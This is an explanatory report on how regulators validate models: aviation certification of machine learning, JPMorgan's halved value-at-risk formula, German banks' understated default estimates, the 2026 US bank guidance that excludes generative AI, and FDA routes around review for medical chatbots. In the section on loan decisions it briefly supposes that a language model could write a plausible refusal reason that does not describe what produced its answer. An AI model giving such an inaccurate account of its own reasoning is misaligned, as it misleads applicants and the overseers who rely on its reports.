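The FAA prefers to gain experience with individual applicants before it writes general guidance. It has held technical meetings on AI since September 2023, and has worked with NASA on a flexible approach called Overarching Properties. An applicant has to argue that a system has three properties:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the engineers defined is correct and complete compared with the behaviour people want.
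- **Correctness:** the system behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

Intent is whether the specification is right, so the FAA's approach puts objective misspecification first. It would apply to a cost function as naturally as to a written requirement. Its weakness is that each applicant brings its own argument, so a newcomer can't tell how much evidence is enough until the FAA has accepted several. Stern found that this kind of uncertainty slowed the first medical devices of a new type.

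Luettig and colleagues applied both EASA's objectives and Overarching Properties to a system that identifies the lights connected to an aircraft's electronics. One neural network flags unfamiliar electrical readings and another names the type and colour of the light. In cabin lighting, a wrong colour is a minor inconvenience, but mistaking another device for a light could start a fire, which the researchers rated as catastrophic. The same technology in emergency lighting would need the highest software level. The researchers met EASA's main objectives, though many of the others did not apply because they concern cooperation with people. Overarching Properties helped them find several weaknesses in their argument for the networks.

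### Has anyone certified a learned function?

In November 2024, Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, "even in entertainment or ground systems". In September 2026, EASA still described the industry as exploring AI assistance for pilots, and named no certified product. Its 2024 guidance uses a visual landing aid developed with the company Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing as trial cases. ACAS Xa isn't an exception, because its table is computed from a model and penalties that people wrote down, and no part of it was learned from examples.

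If machine learning is in fact absent from entertainment systems, DO-178C can't be what kept it out of film recommendations, because the standard sets no objectives for software that can't affect safety. Cost and limited demand are more likely reasons. Luettig and colleagues make the related point that simple, low-risk uses would be the easiest to certify but may not be worth the expense.

The lack of an agreed route to approval is an obstacle for machine-learning systems that advise pilots or control the aircraft. Regulators can't just write one, because there is no generally accepted way to show that a large network will behave acceptably in conditions its makers did not test. Luettig and colleagues list this as an open research problem, along with how to check that the data express what the designers intended. The pace of adoption in these uses therefore seems to depend mostly on methods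 for producing such evidence, and EASA's two-stage rulemaking adds some years.

The final European rules will test this judgement. When the FDA moved medical devices to a lighter class, new submissions rose almost at once. If makers of learned aircraft systems also apply within months, the rules were probably the main obstacle. If they do not apply for years, as happened with makers of ACAS Xa units in the United States after 2020, the main obstacle was something else.

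## JPMorgan's value-at-risk model: a validated model that understated risk

Banks do nearly all the checking of their own risk models, and JPMorgan Chase had a separate group of reviewers for this. In January 2012 the group approved a new value-at-risk model for a trading portfolio, and the reported risk fell by half. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year.

### What value-at-risk measures

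Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of the most a portfolio could lose over a set period, excluding a small share of the worst outcomes. To work out a one-day VaR at the 95% level, a bank can calculate what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of the last 100 trading days. Suppose the six largest losses are $60 million, $20 million, $14 million, $12 million, $11 million and $10 million. Losses exceeded $10 million on only five of the 100 days, so the VaR is $10 million.

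Banks use VaR to set limits. A trading desk with a $15 million limit could add to this portfolio until its VaR reached that figure. VaR also lets managers compare a desk that trades currencies with one that trades bonds without understanding every position.

But VaR doesn't measure how bad the worst days are. If the largest loss were $600 million instead of $60 million, the VaR would still be $10 million. A trader could sell insurance against a rare event, earning a little on 97 days and losing $600 million on each of the other three, and the VaR would show no loss. VaR is therefore a proxy for risk, and traders who want the most profit within a VaR limit have a reason to take the risks it doesn't measure.

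### The guidance in force at the time

According to RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 in the Age of AI* (2026), the 2011 guidance SR 11-7 defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. A VaR calculation in a spreadsheet meets this definition, and the guidance warned that spreadsheets that users had built themselves were especially prone to model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has since replaced SR 11-7.

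Validation under SR 11-7 had three parts. Reviewers examined a model's conceptual soundness, which meant whether its theory, assumptions and data suited the purpose. Ongoing monitoring covered whether the calculation ran as designed. It also included benchmarking, which compares a model's results with those of an alternative. Reviewers used outcomes analysis to compare the model's estimates with what later happened. For a 95% VaR, they could count the days on which losses exceeded the estimate, a method called back-testing. About 12 or 13 such days in a year of 250 trading days would be normal, while 30 would suggest that the VaR was too low.

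The guidance also called for "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve described as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. The guidance said that this depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer who understands a model may still be too junior to stop it, or may stand to gain from its approval.

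### From the breach to the loss

The losses arose in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank had built the portfolio to protect itself against a weak economy. In early 2012 the portfolio was losing money, and the traders in London made it larger. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which published its findings in March 2013, calculated that the net face value of the positions rose from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

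In January the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank above its own limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. The managers who asked for the increase expected a new model, which the reviewers had not yet approved, to cut the office's VaR by 44% and end the breach.

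A mathematician in the London office had developed the model. JPMorgan's internal task force on the losses said in January 2013 that he had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support than he got. At the time he reported to the trader who had told him to develop it. People in the office believed that the old model overstated their risk. That belief may well have been sincere, and replacing a crude model with a better one is a legitimate reason for a risk estimate to fall.

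The task force found some evidence that the bank's Model Review Group hurried its review because of pressure to finish, and that this may have made it more willing to overlook operational faults. One obvious fault was that staff ran the model through a series of Excel spreadsheets, copying data by hand from one to the next. The reviewers described this process as error-prone. They still approved the model at the end of January, with a plan for the office to automate the process, but staff went on copying data by hand.

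The office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and allowed the traders to add positions. But by the end of April the portfolio had breached its risk limits more than 330 times. Another measure, which estimated the loss in an extremely bad year instead of on a bad day, came to $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed that figure as "garbage". The Senate subcommittee later put the actual loss at at least $6.2 billion.

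Managers stopped the trading in late March. In its April results, JPMorgan reported the office's average VaR for the first quarter as $67 million. On 10 May it returned to the old model and revised that average to $129 million. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), published that July, called the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" in the first quarter poor. By the time the task force finished the following January, it had also found a formula error. Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013) used the case to warn other companies about spreadsheets.

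### How one formula halved volatility

The model needed to know how much certain rates moved from one day to the next, as a proportion of their level. The mathematician meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

intended change = (new rate − old rate) ÷ ((new rate + old rate) ÷ 2)

spreadsheet's change = (new rate − old rate) ÷ (new rate + old rate)

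The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the spreadsheet's answer is always half the intended one. The rates in this example are invented.

| Old rate | New rate | Intended change | Spreadsheet's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 3.92% | 1.96% |
| 104 | 101 | −2.93% | −1.46% |
| 101 | 103 | 1.96% | 0.98% |
| | Volatility (standard deviation) | 3.53% | 1.76% |

Volatility measures how widely the rate changes are spread, so halving every change halves the volatility. VaR also halves if the portfolio's gains and losses are proportional to the rate changes.

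The task force thought this error had probably lowered the VaR, but could not establish by how much, because it did not know when the error entered the spreadsheets or whether it affected every instrument. The error may not explain the whole drop from $132 million to $66 million, since the new model also differed from the old one in other ways that were supposed to reduce the estimate.

Verification should have caught the mistake. A tester who entered 100 and 104 and worked out the answer by hand would have found it within minutes, without having to decide how to measure credit risk.

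### Who had a reason to question a lower number?

The coding error went undetected partly because it lowered the office's VaR, which was convenient for the office. The fall of about half was close to what managers had been told to expect, so the people who worked most closely with the number had little reason to look for a mistake. If the spreadsheet had doubled the volatility instead, VaR would have risen far above the office's limit, and the traders would probably have demanded an investigation the same day.

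The Model Review Group was separate from the trading office and could refuse approval, so on paper it met the main conditions for effective challenge. Its staff were competent enough to recognise the danger in the spreadsheets. But the trading office was powerful and needed the model quickly to get back under its limit, and the group had no comparable incentive to delay it.

The review was also weak. The task force found that the reviewers did only limited back-testing and did not compare the new model's results with the old one's. They assumed the new model would be more accurate because it was more sophisticated, but its accuracy was what they were supposed to test. A comparison would have required someone to explain, position by position, why the new model's risk estimate was half the old one's, though the difference alone would not have proved the new model wrong.

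The model might have passed even better back-testing, because the tests relied on losses the traders recorded themselves. A VaR that is too low can look accurate if the recorded losses are also too low. Senate investigators found that the traders had begun to value their positions at favourable prices within the market's range instead of near its midpoint. In July 2012 JPMorgan reduced its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million. Epic's sepsis model had a related weakness, because the doctors whose decisions fed the model also created the records used to judge it.

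The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised JPMorgan's main bank, received routine reports about the breaches and the new model. The Senate subcommittee criticised the agency for not following up on them.

A correct formula might not have prevented the loss. The old model's average of $129 million was well above the office's $95 million limit, so a similar figure from the new model would have kept the office in breach and made it harder to add positions. But JPMorgan had already raised one limit because of the office's VaR, and managers tolerated hundreds of breaches of other limits. VaR also captured little of the cost of selling such a large position once other traders knew that the bank needed to get out. The office disregarded a second, much higher estimate of the risk that the bank had produced.

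### Was JPMorgan unusual?

A single trading office is poor evidence about banks in general. A better test comes from Germany, where Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined the models that banks use to estimate whether companies will repay their loans. These models help determine a bank's required capital, the money from its shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. For a loan without collateral, the minimum is:

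required capital = 8% × risk weight × size of loan

Under the standard approach, a loan to a company without a credit rating has a risk weight of 100%, so a bank needs €8 of capital for every €100 it lends. Since 2007, under the international Basel II agreement, banks have been able to apply to calculate risk weights with their own models. The main input is the probability of default, the estimated chance that the borrower will default within a year, and the bank needs less capital when this estimate is lower.

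German supervisors' checks were stricter than JPMorgan's internal review. Supervisors had to approve each model before it could affect capital requirements, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. The bank then had to validate the model every year and adjust it if defaults did not match the estimates. Loan officers could overrule a model's estimate, but if they did so too often, supervisors could ask for a revision.

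Of the 1,603 banks in the study, 45 large ones chose the model-based approach. Supervisors approved one portfolio at a time, so these banks moved their loans over in stages, taking up to five years. They estimated default probabilities for all their corporate loans, but the estimates affected capital only for approved portfolios. Many companies borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan in an approved portfolio and the other in a portfolio still awaiting approval. The researchers could therefore compare the two banks' estimates, which should have been similar because both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default in the coming year.

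For the same company in the same year, the default estimate was 22 to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital. The difference remained in comparisons of loans within the same bank. Estimates for the approved portfolios were below the actual default rate in every year from 2008 to 2012, while those for portfolios awaiting approval were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

Behn and colleagues used the bank's estimate to sort about 238,000 yearly observations of loans in approved portfolios into four equal groups. The last two columns give the capital needed for €100 of lending without collateral.

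| Bank's estimate of default risk | Actual default rate compared with the estimate | Capital using the bank's estimate | Capital using the actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | More than 8 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Most of the shortfall, €24.4 billion, came from the loans that banks rated safest.

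### Incentives or bad luck?

The recession alone does not explain why the approved models underestimated defaults. Models fitted to good years tend to do this when a recession arrives, and the study begins in 2008. But the recession also affected the portfolios awaiting approval, where the estimates held up much better, and the gap continued through the recovery. The approved models were slightly better at telling which borrowers would default, so they would have done better on a check that looked only at how well a model ranked borrowers. Their estimates were too low overall, however, and the level of the estimates determines how much capital a bank must hold.

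The pattern of errors fits an incentive explanation. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital when the estimate is already low, and that is where banks underestimated most. Banks also gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year if they had less capital to spare or depended more on lending for their income. The largest banks in the group underestimated less than the others, which fits this explanation less well. Behn and colleagues suggest that these banks may have had other ways to reduce their requirements.

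Interest rates are perhaps the strongest evidence. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on loans in approved portfolios and 7.9% on the others, and the gap remained for loans to the same company. This suggests the banks knew the loans in approved portfolios were at least as risky, even though they reported a lower chance of default for them. The researchers inferred these rates from repayment records and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

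Banks can underestimate risk in this way without fraud. The estimated default probability of existing loans did not change noticeably when they moved to the model-based approach, but the underestimation was worse for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. Behn and colleagues think that banks became less likely to record unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's managers. A loan officer who leaves out such a doubt has not falsified anything, and a supervisor reading the file can't see what is missing. Examining the model before approval doesn't help much, because the inputs changed after people had a reason to want a lower result. Many banks also had more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, too many for a supervisor to follow closely.

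The reform also had some benefits. The 45 banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, especially to companies they rated as safe, as regulators had intended. Behn and colleagues did not try to calculate whether the extra lending justified the reduced protection against losses.

### A floor under the models

In December 2017, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, agreed on a partial remedy called the output floor, which limits how far a bank's models can reduce its capital requirement. Once the rule is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets (its assets multiplied by their risk weights) can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. Supervisors can apply this limit without finding out which of the bank's estimates are wrong.

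The European Union introduced the floor at 50% in January 2025. It is scheduled to rise to 55% in 2026 and reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain's floor is scheduled to start in 2027. In the United States, a 2010 law already prevents the largest banks from using internal models to go below the ordinary minimum requirements.

If a bank made only loans of the kind German banks rated safest, the standard approach would require €8 per €100, so a 72.5% floor would require €5.80. That is close to the €6.10 that actual default rates would imply, and about three times the €1.90 that the banks' models produced. The floor does less for the second group of loans, where the actual default rate implies €7.80, and nothing for the third, where the banks' own figure of €6.70 is already above it. Real banks hold a mixture of loans, and the floor applies to the total, so high requirements on some loans can offset low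 ones on others.

The floor also brings back part of the problem Basel II was meant to solve. When every company loan requires the same capital, a bank can earn more by choosing riskier borrowers. When the floor sets a bank's capital requirement, the bank gains nothing from estimating risk more accurately and little from making a safer loan.

The European version has a further weakness. Until the end of 2032, banks may use a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% when they calculate the floor for companies that have no credit rating and a probability of default of no more than 0.5%. The bank estimates that probability itself. Hardly any of the companies in the German study had a credit rating. For the safest loans in the example, the lower risk weight reduces the floor to about €2.90 in 2026 and €3.80 in 2030.

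## The 2026 American bank guidance that leaves out generative AI

In April 2026, the three federal agencies that supervise American banks, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7, the guidance in force when JPMorgan approved its value-at-risk model. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, covers a regression that predicts whether a borrower will default, but not a language model that reads the same borrower's file and recommends a decision. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank chooses its own controls for these systems.

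### Looser guidance for ordinary models

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The agencies set no enforceable standards and state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

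The guidance now defines a "model" as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates. The definition no longer covers simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules with no such theory behind them. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would still qualify, although the mistake in it was a line of spreadsheet arithmetic. But Orrick notes that the agencies dropped the detailed passages on back-testing value-at-risk, comparing a model with alternatives and checking its code. Stronger checks of these kinds might have exposed JPMorgan's error.

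The agencies also put less weight on who does the validation, and now say its quality depends on the rigour of the review and not on the bank's organisational structure. JPMorgan's experience partly supports this view, since its reviewers were separate from the traders and still approved a bad model. But it doesn't show that reviewers who answered to the traders would have done better.

Validation should generally come before a model's first use, but an urgent business need may justify using it earlier. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. JPMorgan's traders could have called their need urgent, because they were over their risk limit. It would have been sensible to stop them from adding positions based on the new number, but the agencies leave that choice to the bank.

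### What could still catch a wrong objective

Much of what remains in SR 26-2 is directly relevant to objectives. The agencies say that effective development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, so that the model suits its intended use. If the care-management score had come with a written purpose, a reviewer could have compared its training label with that purpose.

Reviewers should also compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, judging the results against both the model's objectives and its business use. The care-management score would have met its objective but failed in its business use. Before a bank extends a model to a new use, it should consider analysing that use further. The agencies warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it.

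These principles protect the bank more than its customers. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and their examples are losses, reporting errors and poor management decisions. A wrongly refused applicant may suffer a good deal even when the bank loses little.

### One loan application, two ways to decide it

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications for personal loans. Its regression uses income, debts and payment history to predict each applicant's chance of defaulting within two years. The bank approves 700 people with an average predicted default rate of 3% and refuses 300 with an average of 20%. Two years later, 21 of the 700 have defaulted, which is the 3% that the regression predicted.

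The model looks accurate, but the bank doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the 20% prediction was right, 60 of those 300 people would have defaulted, but if the true rate was 6%, only 18 would have, and the bank may have turned away many good customers. The bank's records would be the same either way. To find out, it could lend to 50 of the 300 at random and expect about ten defaults if the model is right and three if the true rate is 6%. That would cost money, and the agencies don't specifically ask for it.

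Suppose a loan officer gives a language model the same file and asks whether the bank should lend. The model returns "decline" with a paragraph of reasons. If the bank bought a general-purpose model, nobody trained it on this bank's defaults, so a reviewer has no default label to question. The closest thing to a local objective is the wording of the request. "Can this person afford the loan?" and "Will we lose money on this loan?" are different questions, and the model's output might differ between them.

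The bank could still validate the model's recommendations without understanding its internal workings. It could run the model on past borrowers' files and compare the recommendations with who repaid, or change one irrelevant detail in a file and see whether the recommendation changes.

| Duty | Regression | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2's principles on purpose, validation and monitoring | Apply, but not enforceable | Do not apply |
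| The bank's own risk controls | Apply | Apply, and the bank decides what they are |
| No unlawful discrimination | Binding | Binding |
| Specific reasons for a refusal | Binding | Binding, but harder to meet |
| Safe and sound operation | Binding | Binding |

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main fair-lending statute, bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and other traits, and entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. A bank that scores applicants with a regression can calculate which inputs lowered a score most. A language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't describe what produced its answer, so a bank using one could send an applicant a false reason without knowing it.

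Supervision of these duties has eased for both kinds of system. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, meaning unintended differences between groups. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance, with SR 26-2.

The exclusion therefore has less legal effect than it seems to, because the principles aren't enforceable for the regression either. It matters more in daily practice, because a reviewer can cite guidance from three federal agencies to delay the regression, but has to argue from general principles or the bank's own policy to delay the language model.

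The boundary is also hard to apply, because SR 26-2 covers "non-generative, non-agentic AI models" but doesn't define generative AI. Presumably a transformer trained to output a default probability would be covered, but one that writes "decline" would not. If a language model only reads income from a payslip and passes it to a regression, the regression is covered. The quality of the regression's inputs is part of its risk, so a careful reviewer would have to check the language model anyway.

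The way a bank uses a model can also change over time. A bank might buy a language model to summarise loan files, and staff might start asking it which applicants to approve. That takes only a typed question, whereas a new use for the regression normally takes some engineering, which gives somebody a chance to object. The guidance's advice on extending a model's use would be most valuable here, but it doesn't apply to generative AI.

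### Did validation slow machine learning in banks?

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, argued in a letter to the White House that the 2011 guidance is poorly suited to modern AI and delays tools for fraud detection and cybersecurity, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. The group's members pay for the validation and compete with lenders that face fewer rules.

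The group took a different position in 2021, when the agencies asked banks about AI. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reported that some dealers feared rules that would stifle new models. In its reply to the agencies, the Bank Policy Institute (2021) said banks already faced comprehensive requirements that regulators could apply to AI. The group may have believed both statements, since language models improved greatly between them. Each statement also favoured lighter regulation when the group made it.

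In a single letter, the American Bankers Association cited the model risk guidance as proof that supervisors already oversee banks' AI and asked them to update the guidance (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) complained that a lack of regulatory clarity creates barriers, which is a different problem from strict validation and might call for more guidance.

Some evidence comes from sources with less reason to exaggerate the delay. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion article that criticises the exclusion, concedes that rigid use of the old guidance was slowing thoughtful deployment of language models. In October 2025, the OCC (2025) told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year, which suggests that some banks or examiners had been treating annual validation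 as a requirement.

None of this measures how long the delay was. According to The Daily Record (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2025 that regulators were assessing AI risks in finance, but that doesn't show how much validation slowed anyone. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms already used AI, and firms saw data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint. The survey is only weak evidence about American validation because it reports British firms' descriptions of their own obstacles.

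The new threshold could provide a better test of whether validation was the main obstacle to machine learning. Since April 2026, SR 26-2 has been mainly for banks above $30 billion, so banks between $1 billion and $30 billion have lost more guidance than larger ones. If validation was the main obstacle, the spread of machine learning should now speed up at mid-sized banks relative to larger ones. Rogers used the same kind of comparison for reclassified medical devices. A researcher would have to account for mid-sized banks buying more of their models from vendors.

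### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other supervisors have kept generative AI within their general approach to models. Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The statement's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so a language model that outputs "decline" can count as one. Independent validation is one of the statement's five principles, whereas the American agencies now put less emphasis on organisational independence.

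Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. It covers federally regulated financial institutions of every size, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. Small Canadian lenders therefore get guidance that small American banks mostly don't, though supervisors expect less work on less risky models.

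The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They explicitly include generative AI and AI agents, and would apply to all financial institutions. Each institution would keep a list of its AI uses and rate them by impact, complexity and how heavily it relies on them.

All three would probably cover the loan officer's language model. But a wider scope doesn't mean that these supervisors catch more wrong objectives, and Canada's guideline hasn't taken effect yet.

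### The promised request for information

When the American agencies issued SR 26-2, they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Agencies use such requests to gather evidence before writing rules, but the requests themselves create none. The agencies had not issued this one by mid-June, according to the security company DefenseStorm (2026), and there was still no sign of it in early December, more than seven months after SR 26-2.

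Meanwhile, regulators were questioning banks in June about their use of AI, in writing and in conversation, but had not yet told them what to do, according to The Daily Record. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. By October, six people familiar with the matter were describing stepped-up efforts to contain AI risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

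On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the administration's current name for AI. The framework is meant mostly for generative and agentic systems, and the uses it covers include credit decisions. Examiners may consider how serious a failure would be, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

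The OCC's framework partly fills the gap left by SR 26-2. Before deployment, a bank may document what a system is and isn't designed to do, which data it can use and when a person must review its work, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Such documentation would help with a language model that drifts from summarising files to approving loans. But the OCC defines "purpose" in the framework as the actions a system is permitted to take, so a bank could list them all without stating what a good lending decision is.

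The OCC does not expect banks to use its framework to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and doesn't bind the other two federal agencies.

### Should the agencies have left generative AI out?

The main argument for the exclusion is that the old validation procedures suit generative AI badly. A bank can validate a regression and then leave it unchanged for a year, but a vendor may update a language model every few months, and the model may give different answers about the same file on different days. Detailed rules written in April 2026 might have been out of date by the autumn. Waiting is also risky, because criminals use AI against banks, and American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*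 says this danger has outpaced traditional governance. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, believes that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology, according to Campbell's *Fed's Bowman* (2026). But Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that she has also called for an assessment of whether the guidance on AI is "fit for the future".

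The opinion article in American Banker supports removing a framework that doesn't fit but objects to doing so without a replacement. Its main concern is chains of agents, where each agent works from the previous one's output. If five agents each get 95% of cases right, their errors are independent, and one error spoils the result, the chain gets 0.95⁵ of cases right, or about 77%. Validating each agent separately would not reveal this lower accuracy.

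The article also notes that the GAO found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, even though it was labelled as guidance. The Act defines "rule" broadly enough to include many non-binding statements, so the GAO's decision mainly concerned whether the agencies had to submit the text to Congress.

SR 26-2 exempts new kinds of AI because they are new, which is an odd reason to do so. The FDA does the opposite and puts new types of medical device in its strictest class by default. The agencies that issued SR 26-2 also say that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. By that measure, a language model that decides on loans deserves more scrutiny than a regression.

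The agencies could have excluded generative AI from the detailed testing procedures but still applied to it the principles about purpose, outcomes and new uses. Those principles don't depend on how a model works, and the OCC's later framework applies similar ideas to the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, likewise argues that examiners already have tools they can use.

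Whether examiners can press a bank to act is a separate dispute. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue supervisory criticism. Under those policies, an examiner might recognise a badly chosen objective and still struggle to make the bank change it.

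Leaving generative AI out of the guidance may not speed up its use at every bank. A cautious bank is in much the same position as the pioneers in Stern's study of medical devices, because it can't tell what an examiner will later consider unsafe. It may hold back while a bolder competitor goes ahead, in which case the banks least worried about mistakes would be the first to let language models make lending decisions.

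## General-purpose chatbots used for medical advice

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with an AI component but none with generative AI, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive. Yet OpenAI reported in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Clinicians also use generative AI tools heavily, according to OpenEvidence's records.

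A footnote in the American guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, including banks' language models. General chatbots can fall outside medical regulation without an explicit exclusion, because their makers don't have to declare a medical purpose.

### The closest the FDA has come

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, may count as an exception to the claim that the FDA has authorised no generative AI. In June 2026 its maker announced FDA clearance for what it calls the first medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app tells them how much insulin to take under their clinician's plan.

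The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. It describes the dosing logic as deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) concludes that a language model probably handles the conversation while a fixed rule works out the dose. It also warns that the June announcement might concern a newer clearance that the FDA had not yet listed.

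If it was the same product, the FDA in effect reviewed a dose calculator with a new way to enter the numbers. The review took 85 days, about a quarter of the time the FDA spent on the first sepsis device, and UpDoc did not have to submit a clinical study. The objective was easy to defend because the patient's own clinician chooses the target blood sugar. Innolitics points out that the main risk from the language model is passing on the wrong facts. If a patient says "eighteen" and the software records "eighty", the fixed rule will be applied correctly to the wrong number. The FDA summary describes usability studies and software testing but gives no figures for how accurately the app records what patients say.

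Later announcements haven't changed the count. In September the FDA cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. But *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes a conventional use, detecting and locating abnormalities such as lung nodules. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement from late November, is about software that drafts whole radiology reports. Despite the designation, Harrison.ai needs the FDA's authorisation to sell the product.

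### Three ways to avoid review

The simplest way for a chatbot maker to avoid medical device regulation is to state that the product is not intended for medical use. OpenAI describes its health feature as support for medical care and says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Users can still ask it for a diagnosis, but the FDA judges a product's intended use mainly by what its maker claims.

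A maker can also describe its product as promoting general wellness. The FDA doesn't review low-risk products of this kind, and in January 2026 it widened the category considerably. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) illustrates the change with WHOOP, which makes fitness wearables. The FDA had warned WHOOP that its blood pressure feature was a medical device because measuring blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosis. Under the new policy, a non-invasive product may estimate blood pressure or even blood glucose if the maker intends the result solely for wellness and the product does not guide treatment. It may suggest that the user see a professional, but may not give an abnormal reading as the reason. Gonzalez and Newberger, who are lawyers, expect this to confuse people.

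Generative AI products were already reaching the market through the wellness route before the change. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to turn users' data into personal recommendations. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom said the feature needed no premarket submission.

Software for health professionals can use the exemption for decision support, which has four criteria that Epic's sepsis model arguably relied on. The FDA loosened its reading of these criteria on the same day in January. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor a single recommendation counted as a device. Now the FDA will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It takes the same approach to some risk scores, including one that predicts future heart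 problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A score that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours still needs review. Makers can also now describe their algorithms in less detail.

Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA is choosing not to enforce the law on this software, rather than saying the law doesn't cover it, and could change its mind. The agency also made both changes without asking for public comment. They generally welcome a lighter approach to low-risk software, but warn that a risk score nobody has properly validated can endanger patients.

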